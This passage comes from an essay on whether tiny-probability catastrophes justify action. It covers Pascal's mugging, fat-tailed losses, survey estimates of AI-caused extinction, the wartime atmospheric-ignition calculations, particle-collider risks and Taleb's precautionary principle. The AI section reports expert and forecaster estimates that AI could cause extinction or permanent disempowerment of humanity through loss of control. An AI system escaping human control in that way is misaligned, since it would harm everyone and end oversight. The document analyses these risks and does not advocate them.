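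Grouping losses into bands, each covering a tenfold range of sizes, makes the boundary easier to see. At an index of 1.5, each band contributes about a third as much expected loss as the band below it, and at 1.1 about four-fifths as much. At exactly 1, all bands contribute equally. Below 1, each larger and less likely band contributes more than the one before, and this continues indefinitely unless losses have a ceiling. The mugger's offers work like a power law with an index below 1.

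Harm to people now alive has a ceiling. Suppose the tail index is 1.1, the smallest event kills one person and the largest kills all eight billion. Events rarer than one in a billion then account for about 6.5% of expected deaths, compared with 15% if there were no ceiling. A one in 10 quadrillion chance of killing everybody, the probability Pascal gave the mugger, amounts to less than a millionth of an expected death. Extinction becomes a Pascal's mugging only if someone counts a much larger loss than the present population, usually all the people who might otherwise live in the future.

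A fat-tail argument is a Pascalian case if its conclusion depends on outcomes with vanishingly small probabilities. A simple test is to delete those outcomes and see whether the decision changes. Before Weitzman sets a floor on consumption, his theorem fails this test because its infinite result comes from ever more remote outcomes. His worked example passes because it starts from a 0.5% chance of catastrophe.

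The unknown-tail argument is harder to classify because it involves assuming a fat tail without specifying how fat. Someone who knows nothing about a technology can't tell whether its tail index is 1.1 or 1.5, yet the share of expected harm from one-in-a-billion events is 150 times larger at 1.1. If ignorance also requires allowing for an index below 1 and no ceiling on the harm, the least probable outcomes dominate the calculation, and the argument becomes a Pascal's mugging.

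### The price of each way out

A theory of choice can refuse the mugger in several ways, but Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory has some unattractive consequence. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999 squared, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance of getting them by only 0.1%. The ticket is more likely to fail than to work by the 693rd exchange, and after 50,000 exchanges its chance of working is less than one in a billion trillion.

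Anyone who stops trading must at some point turn down a vastly larger payoff to avoid a tiny fall in its probability, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. Accepting every trade leads to what they call recklessness, which is giving up a sure good for an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently large one. The only other option is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. They also describe a parallel problem for losses, where they think timidity is even harder to defend because another year of suffering doesn't seem to matter less when there have already been many.

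Bounded utility is a form of timidity. If happy days can never be worth more in total than, say, a trillion times the contents of the wallet, Pascal should keep it. Capping the disutility of extinction avoids the dismal theorem's conclusion in the same way. But the value of helping people here then depends on how close the total value in the universe already is to the cap. Beckstead and Thomas object that greatly improving hundreds of millions of lives in extreme poverty could then count as trivial because many good things once happened in remote galaxies. Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020) makes a similar objection using events in ancient Egypt.

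Another response is to ignore tiny probabilities. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, recommends treating very small probabilities as zero regardless of what is at stake. Beckstead and Thomas trace the idea to a 1714 letter by Nicolaus Bernoulli. One problem with this rule is that what it excludes depends on how outcomes are counted. Ten more years of life could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, so the rule might require ignoring all of them. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by discounting the extreme ends of the whole distribution except to break ties, although they find other faults with this version.

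For fat tails, the effect of ignoring unlikely outcomes depends on the probability threshold. At a tail index of 1.5, ignoring the worst billionth of outcomes makes little difference, but ignoring the worst hundredth removes much of the reason to buy insurance. People sometimes act as if they ignore risks that large. Wilkinson cites an experiment in which subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss, and treats such results as a reason to distrust intuitions about small probabilities.

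Monton also argues that nobody lives long enough for long-shot bets to average out. Wilkinson accepts that this argument has some force when only a person's own interests are at stake, but replies that how well the world goes depends on many people's choices. If eight billion people each ignored a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone, about eight people would die.

A different approach is to assign lower probabilities to larger promises. If a promise ten times as large is at least ten times less likely to be true, the mugger gains nothing by raising the offer. Yudkowsky considered penalising hypotheses that require large computations, but called this "a hack" and was unsure whether it was true. The same penalty would favour the idea that galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, since that universe takes less computing. If the penalty were proportional to the number of victims,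 showing that a pathogen could kill everyone would require eight billion times stronger evidence than showing that it could kill one person.

The idea works better as a rule about unsupported claims. The mugger can easily name a larger number, so the number isn't evidence of anything. But this rule doesn't help against the mugger in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub who asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint. That mugger relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and on the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it.

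Wilkinson instead accepts the conclusion, which he calls fanaticism. He imagines having $2,000 to give either to bednets, which will certainly save one life, or to speculative research into a form of computing that might run blissful minds in the distant future, which has a tiny chance of creating infinitely many such lives. Wilkinson defends funding the research, however small the chance. His most direct argument resembles the devil's offers. If some larger payoff always makes up for a slightly lower probability, repeating the trade leads to fanaticism. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that rejecting fanaticism in every case conflicts with three very plausible principles, one of which is that any outcome could be made better or worse.

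Fanaticism has its own problems. Beckstead and Thomas argue that reckless theories rank any chance of an infinite reward above any guaranteed finite one, which leads back to Pascal's original wager about God. One reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that anybody could control a fanatic by making a few unfounded claims with big enough numbers in them. A fanatic also couldn't use the mechanism, tail-evidence and propagation tests to dismiss concerns about a technology. Even if printing failed all three, it would still have some chance of causing a catastrophe, and so would refusing to print.

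These disagreements matter much less when the probabilities are not tiny. Someone who caps utility at a high level, someone who ignores one-in-a-billion chances, and a fanatic can all agree to insure a house against a 1% risk of fire.

### Estimates for AI

Yudkowsky complained in 2009 that people were calling arguments Pascal's wagers just because the payoff was large. His example was cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival. He thought the wager's faults, which an argument with a large payoff need not share, were that the probability is tiny and that equally tiny probabilities favour the opposite action. For example, some other god might punish people for being Christian.

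Whether alarm about AI amounts to a Pascal's mugging depends on how probable a catastrophe is. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* suggests that risks of roughly one in a million or more should not raise this worry, because people routinely pay to prevent or insure against risks that small. Typical estimates of the risk from AI are thousands of times higher.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
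|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI experts in a forecasting tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | The same | 0.38% |
| Experts on a forecasting panel, 2026 | An AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 62% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 70% |

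The first row comes from a survey of 2,778 researchers that asked about extinction in several ways. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes this version, which asked about the chance of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That includes futures in which people survive but lose control for good. The mean answer was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because some respondents gave very high figures. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the question's framing.

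The answer also depends heavily on who is asked. In the 2026 study, the audience at a public Harvard event on the subject answered an adapted version of the question before the event began, and their mean answer was 50.5%. They had chosen to attend, and they answered more than two years after the researchers did, by which time AI had advanced considerably.

The 2022 tournament lasted months and paid participants to persuade one another. Its superforecasters, people with training and strong records in forecasting, gave a median estimate about one-eighth of the experts'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey conducted in May and June, found that superforecasters thought a less extreme harm, a major AI-driven event, was more likely than experts did.

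Together, the superforecasters' two figures give a rough idea of how fat a tail they imply. Extinction would kill eight billion people, 160 million times as many as an event that kills 50, but the forecasters rate it only about 180 times less likely. A power law through those two points has an index of about 0.3, and extinction would account for around 70% of the expected deaths. The comparison is crude because the two surveys were four years apart and had different deadlines, and an event costing $100 billion might kill nobody. Even so, extinction dominates the total with a probability of about 1 in 260, far higher than the mugger's.

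Newer figures for extinction are mostly higher but come from weaker samples. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) gave the researchers' question to 241 AI language models from 33 developers, and the headline answer was 10%. This is poor independent evidence, since the models learned from text that already contained such estimates. In September 2026 the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) objects that figures like this sound scientific but have no data behind them. The same week, the researcher Paul Christiano described a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, without giving a number (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).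 *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in another recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. People could hold that policy view for many reasons besides extinction.

If any of the published medians is roughly right, AI is not a Pascalian case for a government. It can look more like one to an individual, whose work or donation will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives. But reducing the chance of extinction by even one in a billion saves eight expected lives, counting only people now alive. The argument becomes Pascalian if the reduction is far smaller and the case for acting depends on counting trillions of future lives.

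### Whether such estimates can guide policy

The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that critics of AI risk warnings forget an elementary rule of safety: the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's management aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk nearer 1 in 100.

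Price takes his benchmark for acceptable risk from commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. He regards this as a very crude upper limit for a technology that might threaten the species. A one-in-10-million risk to eight billion people still means 800 expected deaths. Price concludes that people who want to set the risk aside carry most of the burden of proof, and that few of them have considered how certain they would need to be.

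Price's rule is sound but incomplete, because it sets no lower limit on probability. As the stakes grow, the probability needed to justify alarm approaches zero, so a mugger who threatens 3^^^^3 people easily meets the requirement. The rule also applies to too many technologies. Nobody in 1450 could have shown that the chance of printing ending in catastrophe was below 1 in 10 million. AI stands out in Price's argument because he advises listening to experts, and leading AI scientists are among those giving the warning.

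Narayanan and Kapoor deny that the experts know enough to put a probability on human extinction by AI. Writing in AI as Normal Technology in 2024, they describe three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to use the frequency of past cases, as with car accidents, but human extinction by AI has no close precedent. The second is to use a reliable theory, but nobody has one for technological progress and how governments will respond to it. The third is personal judgement, but in the 2022 tournament the AI experts' upper-quartile estimate was at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower-quartile estimate. The participants' written reasons contained no quantitative models of the danger.

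A forecaster's record on other questions can't show whether their estimates of very small probabilities are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1%. To have a 95% chance of showing that this forecaster is worse, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore overstate one-in-a-million risks by a factor of 10,000 throughout a career without their scores revealing it. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to go into the field, and those worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it.

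Narayanan and Kapoor's main concern is how governments might use the numbers. Multiplying a 1% probability of extinction by billions of lives gives a case for drastic measures, such as stopping AI development. If all possible future lives are also counted, preventing extinction takes priority over everything else, a step they compare to Pascal's wager. They think a state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. They recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible.

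These criticisms are strong reasons not to treat 5% as a measurement, but they don't show that the true figure is tiny, as it would have to be for the case to be Pascalian. Someone who gives the researchers' median only 10% credence and otherwise thinks the risk is zero still gets 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the one-in-a-million threshold. One reader of the essay similarly argued that if the forecasts are so unreliable, its authors can't be confident in their own claims that restricting AI is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk.

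This kind of averaging can be abused, however. Giving 10% credence to anyone who announces an 80% chance that aliens will land produces an 8% chance of a landing. The person doing the averaging needs some reason to take the original estimate seriously, and a survey of how many people share it doesn't provide one. With AI, that reason would have to come from the experts' causal explanation for their estimates.

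Price also disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor less than their opposite burdens of proof suggest. Price writes about whether to take a danger seriously and wants institutions to investigate it, while Narayanan and Kapoor write about when a government may restrict what people do. A probability that is too uncertain to justify banning a technology can still be high enough to justify funding research into whether the danger is real.

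## Atmospheric ignition and particle colliders

Physicists have twice investigated whether their own work could destroy the world. During the Second World War, some worried that an atomic bomb would set the air on fire. In 1999, members of the public began asking whether particle colliders could create something that would consume the Earth. Each fear involved a specific chain of events, and physicists could calculate whether it would happen. The unknown-tail argument therefore suits these cases less well than it might seem to, even though nobody had records of such accidents and the worst outcome was the death of everyone.

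### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942, Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists at Berkeley what an atomic explosion would do to the nitrogen in the air. Nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy made nearby nitrogen fuse too, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who later ran the theoretical division at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, told the story in a 1991 interview that appears in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe meanwhile worked out whether the nuclei would fuse and found it "just incredibly unlikely".

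Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a fuller calculation in LA-602, a secret Los Alamos report from August 1946. A reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy, so they compared the two rates at different temperatures.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and the three physicists deliberately overestimated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that nuclei with enough energy to overcome their electrical repulsion would fuse whenever they touched. They also assumed that every fusion would release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the yield of the most energetic reaction they thought could be common.

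Most of the energy is lost through radiation. Hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, and the electrons radiate it as they swerve past other nuclei. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes. On these assumptions, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, or safety factor, was in the thousands at lower temperatures but fell to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV (roughly 100 billion degrees).

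A safety factor of 1.6 would be worryingly small if a bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. The fusion reactions produce fast helium nuclei that travel about 57 metres through air, so they would carry their energy out of a hot region with a smaller radius and into the cold air around it. Heating a sphere of that radius to 10 MeV would take about 1,500 tonnes of fissile material, equivalent to about 25,000 megatons of TNT, even if all of it split and all the energy went into the air. The first atomic bomb, exploded at the Trinity site in New Mexico in July 1945, released about 0.025 megatons. The three physicists estimated that at most 1% of a fission bomb's energy could heat the air in this way, so the Trinity bomb was too weak by a factor of about 100 million. The light escaping from a sphere that large would also take extra energy from the electrons.

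Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still mentioned a distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way. They recommended further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would require 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as the water contains and a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons.

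Bethe (1946) had already offered the public a separate check, based on stars. The air around a bomb reaches about a million degrees, while the centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million, and stars contain plenty of every element common in air or water. If those elements could react violently at such temperatures, the stars would have used them up or would give off far more energy. Stars keep burning only because their radiation takes so long to escape. In a small volume of water at 20 million degrees, radiation would remove energy at least 10^26 times faster than fusion supplied it. Bethe treated the stars as supplementary evidence because physicists work out their internal temperatures partly from theory. They still provide a limit independent of the calculation, which applies even to reactions nobody thought to include in it.

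### The three-in-a-million figure and Castle Bravo

Popular accounts sometimes say the wartime physicists put the risk at three in a million. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the source, a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck about a conversation with Compton. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, but that the calculated chance was slightly less. After a radiation physicist repeated the figure in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible".

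There are good reasons to doubt Buck's account. Philip Ball notes in Nautilus that many of Compton's remarks in the article repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, and wonders how much of the interview took place. Bethe told Horgan that Compton had not seen Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's. LA-602 can't be the source of the number either, because it compares rates of energy gain and loss and doesn't give a probability. If Compton did set such a limit, he was prepared to accept about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of 2.3 billion people. Buck's readers could not check the physics, because LA-602 stayed secret until 1973.

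Bethe's judgment that ignition was "impossible" assumed that the physicists had left out nothing important. Designers from the same laboratory later made such an omission in their calculations for Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test on 1 March 1954. They expected a yield of between 4 and 8 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15. They understood the relevant nuclear physics but had neglected the reactions of lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb's fuel, which turned out to supply most of the energy. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses the test as an example of a model that failed even though the theory behind it was sound. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

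An error of that size, a factor of two to four, would have been enough to cancel the safety factor of 1.6 in LA-602. The conclusion would still have held, because even Castle Bravo released less than a thousandth of the energy needed to heat enough air. The wartime physicists had studied the nitrogen in air with great care, but the nuclear astrophysicist Michael Wiescher explains in Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth’s atmosphere on fire?* (2024) that they overlooked the bomb's neutrons, which turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. That carbon has since spread through the living world, apparently without harm.

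### Strangelets, vacuum decay and black holes

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, was built to smash gold nuclei together. As *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts, the physicist Frank Wilczek replied in *Scientific American* to a letter asking whether the collider might create a black hole. He wrote that this was not credible but raised another possibility, a strangelet disaster, which he called "not plausible". Newspapers took up the story, and before the end of the month the laboratory's director had asked Wilczek and three other physicists to report on the danger.

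Ordinary nuclei contain two types of quark, up and down. Strange matter would also contain a third, the strange quark, and some theorists have suggested that strange matter might be more stable than ordinary matter. If so, a small lump of it, called a strangelet, could convert any nucleus it absorbed into more strange matter. A positively charged strangelet would repel nuclei, which are also positive, and stay small, but a negatively charged one would attract them and could grow until it had converted the whole planet.

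*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes the physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson on what would have to be true for strangelets made at RHIC to be dangerous. Strangelets would have to exist, which they thought conceivable, and form fairly stable lumps, which they thought unlikely. The lumps would need a negative charge, although theory strongly favours a positive one. RHIC would also have to be able to make strangelets, which they considered "exceedingly unlikely".

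Vacuum decay would be worse. Empty space may not be in its lowest energy state, and a violent enough disturbance might tip a small region of it into a lower one. That region would expand at the speed of light, and apparently nothing could live inside it.

Concern about black holes grew with the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a more powerful machine at the CERN laboratory near Geneva. If space has extra dimensions, gravity could be strong enough at tiny distances for the LHC to make microscopic black holes. Physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate at once by giving off Hawking radiation. But in 2001 two physicists suggested using colliders to test the theory behind this prediction, and critics asked what would happen if the theory was wrong, since a black hole that did not evaporate might settle inside the Earth and swallow it.

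All these fears pass the mechanism test, because a sceptic can examine each step. Strangelets, vacuum decay and burning air also pass the propagation test, since each would convert its surroundings without further human action. A stable black hole would also keep growing by itself, although it would not reproduce. None of them passes the tail-evidence test, because there are no small accidents of these kinds to count, as there are with asteroid impacts. Passing two of the three tests therefore does not show that a danger is real, but it gave the physicists a good reason to check and a list of steps to work through.

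### Collisions that already happen in nature

Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly hit the Earth, the Moon and the stars, many with far more energy than any collider can produce. If these collisions could create something that destroys planets, they should have destroyed the Moon and many visible stars long ago. Piet Hut and Martin Rees first made this argument in 1983, about vacuum decay. In terms of Weitzman's n + k rule, these natural collisions make n enormous.

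This kind of evidence matters more for colliders than it did for the bomb. Bethe could point out that nuclei in the air around a bomb have less energy than those in ordinary laboratory experiments, so his calculation involved little guesswork. Colliders are built to reach higher energies, and he warned in the same article that physicists should be cautious about those, "where new phenomena will certainly come in".

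The cosmic-ray argument is weaker for strangelets than it first appears, because a cosmic ray hits a nucleus that is almost standing still. Anything the collision makes flies off at high speed and has less chance to interact with other nuclei, but a head-on collision between two beams in a collider could leave a strangelet moving slowly. Arnon Dar and colleagues addressed this in 1999 by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Magnetic fields in the galaxy would slow any strangelets produced, and new stars would absorb them as they formed. A dangerous strangelet would destroy its star, so the rate at which astronomers see stars explode limits how common such strangelets can be. Ord and colleagues report that this gave a risk of less than 2 in a billion per year of running RHIC.

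The Brookhaven committee's *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* relied on both theory and the survival of the Moon. The four physicists concluded that well-established physical laws "firmly excluded" the proposed mechanisms. They also thought that a dangerous event, though immeasurably unlikely anywhere, was less likely at RHIC than at the lower energies of other accelerators at Brookhaven and CERN, which had already collided heavy nuclei for several years.

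In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument from survival. Even if cosmic rays destroyed most planets, any observers would still find that their own planet had survived, so the Earth's survival can't show that such disasters are rare. They used the Earth's age instead. If disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before disaster had time to strike, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that natural disasters of this kind happen to a planet less than once in a billion years on average. Combining this with the Brookhaven committee's analysis, they put the risk from colliders at less than one in a trillion per year.

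Their correction matters most for vacuum decay, since nobody could watch it happen from a safe distance. People could survive the destruction of a remote star and notice that stars of that kind were missing. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano used this kind of evidence in their 2008 study of black holes at the LHC. They gave three arguments, each of which serves as a backup if the previous one fails:

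1. Several different physical theories imply that microscopic black holes decay almost at once.
2. If they don't decay, they probably can't lose their electric charge either. Ordinary matter would slow down a charged black hole made by a cosmic ray and trap it inside the Earth, which would have been destroyed long ago.
3. If they neither decay nor stay charged, those made by cosmic rays could pass straight through the Earth, but very dense stars would stop them. Any type that could swallow the Earth quickly would swallow white dwarfs and neutron stars much faster, and astronomers can see that these stars are old. The remaining types would take longer to consume the Earth than its natural lifetime.

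If each of the three arguments has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a million. The arguments are not fully independent, because they share some assumptions about gravity, but together they are much stronger than any one of them. Both colliders have since run for years without incident. This is only weak evidence that they are safe, because a machine with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the Earth would almost certainly have the same record.

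### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

A safety report that puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion gives the chance of disaster if its own argument is sound. Ord and colleagues write X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound. The overall probability is then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X given A. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, and disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is, the second term comes to one in a million. That is a thousand times the figure in the safety report.

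A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. The argument by Dar and colleagues has about 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they calculated.

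A calculation can be wrong because of a flaw in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody in his day knew that radioactivity heats it from within. The designers of Castle Bravo had a good theory but left a reaction out of their model. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

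The table applies the formula to a disaster that would kill 6.5 billion people, the world population that Ord and colleagues used.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is sound | Chance that it is unsound | Chance of disaster if it is unsound | Overall chance | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million | 6,500 |
| 1 in 10^40 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 6,500 |
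| 1 in 10^40 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.15% | 1 in 7 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10^40 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 billion | 0.65 |

The figure of 1 in 10^40 comes from a talk by Mangano, who said the chance of a black-hole disaster at the LHC was lower than that. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that such a number means little, because the chance that the estimate is wrong is so much larger. In the first two rows, replacing one in a billion with 1 in 10^40 barely changes the answer, which supports this objection.

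The third row is an example from Ord and colleagues. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsound, then the chance of disaster given an unsound argument must be below 0.15%. They thought it "overly bold" to assume this without a substantive argument. They concluded that the existing safety report should not be the final assessment and called for more work by a group that included non-physicists.

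The last row shows how much depends on the third column, which is the hardest to estimate. An unsound safety argument can still have a true conclusion. Ord and colleagues note that RHIC had relied on a flawed argument for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found the gap. After fixing it, Tegmark and Bostrom calculated a limit on the risk that was 2,000 times lower than Dar and colleagues' limit. This is one example, and the two limits come from different methods, but it shows that a flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean the danger is greater.

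### How much risk is acceptable

The limit of 1,000 expected deaths was only an illustration. The Brookhaven committee declined to choose an acceptable level of risk, while Dar and colleagues called their limit of 2 in a billion per year "a safe and stringent upper bound". The physicist Adrian Kent criticised this approach in a 2004 paper, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. With six billion people alive, a risk of 2 in a billion per year allows for up to 120 expected deaths over ten years. Kent compared this with government policy on other hazards. He found that matching the standards for radiation would require a risk of no more than about 1 in 10 billion per year, a twentieth of Dar and colleagues' limit, even if the lives of future generations counted for nothing.

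This is a strong criticism of using the astronomical limits alone as proof of safety. It doesn't show that RHIC was dangerous, since an upper limit is compatible with a true risk of zero, and the committee relied mainly on theoretical arguments. In a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent says he aims to test the arguments, not to show that the risk is too large. He points out that when global catastrophe is at stake, even a one-in-a-million chance of error is "far from negligible". One neglected possibility is that positively charged strangelets could be dangerous if they reached the Sun or a fusion reactor. Kent suggests, as do Ord and colleagues, that one group should make the case for safety and another should try to find flaws in it.

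### Whether the formula proves too much

No safety argument is certain, so the formula assigns some risk to every action. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that it would forbid dropping a pencil, because nobody can completely rule out that this would destroy the world. They reply that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to cause such a disaster, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause one. The expected losses from the two choices then cancel out. The same reply works for printing, since nobody in 1450 had described how a press could kill everyone.

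If we count just the people now alive, the losses only need to cancel approximately. With 6.5 billion people, a difference of less than 1 in 10 billion between the two risks amounts to less than one expected death. Counting vast numbers of future lives would bring back Pascal's mugging with or without the formula.

The formula is a standard rule of probability, so if the argument proves too much, the error comes from assuming a substantial chance of disaster wherever nobody has ruled one out. For example, physicists can cool atoms to less than a billionth of a degree above absolute zero, which is colder than any known place in nature, so no natural experiment has tested those conditions. Nobody believes that each new record carries about 10 million expected deaths, but that figure would follow if the experimenters had no safety argument and had to assume a 0.15% chance of disaster.

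Colliders differ from other technologies because physicists had described how a disaster could happen. But anyone can invent a mechanism for disaster, so a mechanism should raise the estimated risk only as far as its steps are plausible. Even if the cosmic-ray argument about strangelets failed completely, a disaster would still require strangelets to be stable, have a negative charge and be something a collider can make. If each of these conditions had a 1% chance, the chance of all three would be one in a million, as in the last row of the table. These percentages are invented, and the conditions may not be independent. Still, this is the kind of substantive argument that Ord and colleagues asked for, and it depends on the physics of strangelets.

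Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take safety reports at face value, the remaining 10% raises a one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in 10 million. This seems like a sound warning against trusting extremely small numbers in safety reports. It doesn't show that the true risk is usually that high, because the calculation assumes a one in 1,000 chance of disaster when the safety argument fails.

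Price considers a similar objection to his rule about catastrophic failures, and answers it partly by looking at who is raising the concern. Both of the fears in physics would have passed this test, since Teller and Wilczek were leading experts. The test is a sensible way to choose what to investigate, and asking four physicists for a report costs very little compared with building a collider. But Wilczek himself thought a strangelet disaster implausible, so a regulator would also need to ask how likely the experts think the danger is, and why.

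## Genetically modified crops and nuclear power

Physicists could check the fears about colliders because somebody had described, step by step, how the disaster would happen. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that society should refuse some technologies even when nobody can describe the disaster. Nassim Taleb is a former trader who writes about extreme events, and his co-authors are a philosopher, a mathematician and two researchers on complex systems. They answer critics who say that precaution leads to paralysis, because nothing is completely safe, by restricting the precautionary principle to irreversible harms that could spread everywhere. They conclude that small-scale nuclear power is acceptable and genetically modified crops are not.

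Under the principle, nobody should take an action with a suspected risk of severe global harm without near-certainty that it is safe, and its proponents must supply the proof. An earlier version, the 1992 Rio Declaration, says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Tagliabue (2015), in *The nonsensical GMO pseudo-category and a precautionary rabbit hole*, objects that this is a major change. The Rio text lets governments act against a danger before they have proof of it, while Taleb and colleagues would stop everyone else from acting until there is proof of safety.

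### The arithmetic of ruin

Taleb and colleagues argue that people misjudge risks of ruin, or irrecoverable loss, by looking at them one at a time. If each exposure has an independent probability p of causing ruin, the chance of ruin at some point in n exposures is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Exposures | Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin | Each has a 1 in a billion chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1 in 10 million |
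| 10,000 | 63% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 million | almost certain | 1 in 1,000 |

Anyone who accepts a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin once has the same reason to accept it again, and after enough repetitions ruin is nearly certain. Taleb and colleagues therefore want society to treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion holds only if the exposures continue indefinitely and do not become safer. If the first carries a 1 in 10,000 risk and each later one is half as risky as the one before, the total risk never exceeds 2 in 10,000. The number of exposures may also be modest. According to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025), the Philippines has approved 225 genetic modifications for food, feed, processing or planting. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing ruin, the total risk would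 be about 2%, which would be intolerable. At one in a billion each, it would be about 1 in 4 million, and the formula cannot be used to determine which value of p is right.

Refusing a technology leaves other risks of ruin in place. An asteroid impact of a size that happens on average once every hundred million years has a 63% chance of happening in the next hundred million years, whether or not people grow genetically modified crops. Over a long enough period, some kind of ruin is nearly certain under every policy, so a government has to compare how much each policy raises or lowers the risk.

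### Four quadrants

Taleb and colleagues classify risks by whether the harm stays local or can spread through the whole system, and by whether its distribution has a thin or a fat tail. They give human weight as an example of a thin tail and wealth as an example of a fat one, since one person can be richer than the poorest two billion combined.

| | Local harm | Systemic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tail | Safe | Safe, with calculated risks |
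| Fat tail | Safe, with rigorous risk management | The precautionary principle applies |

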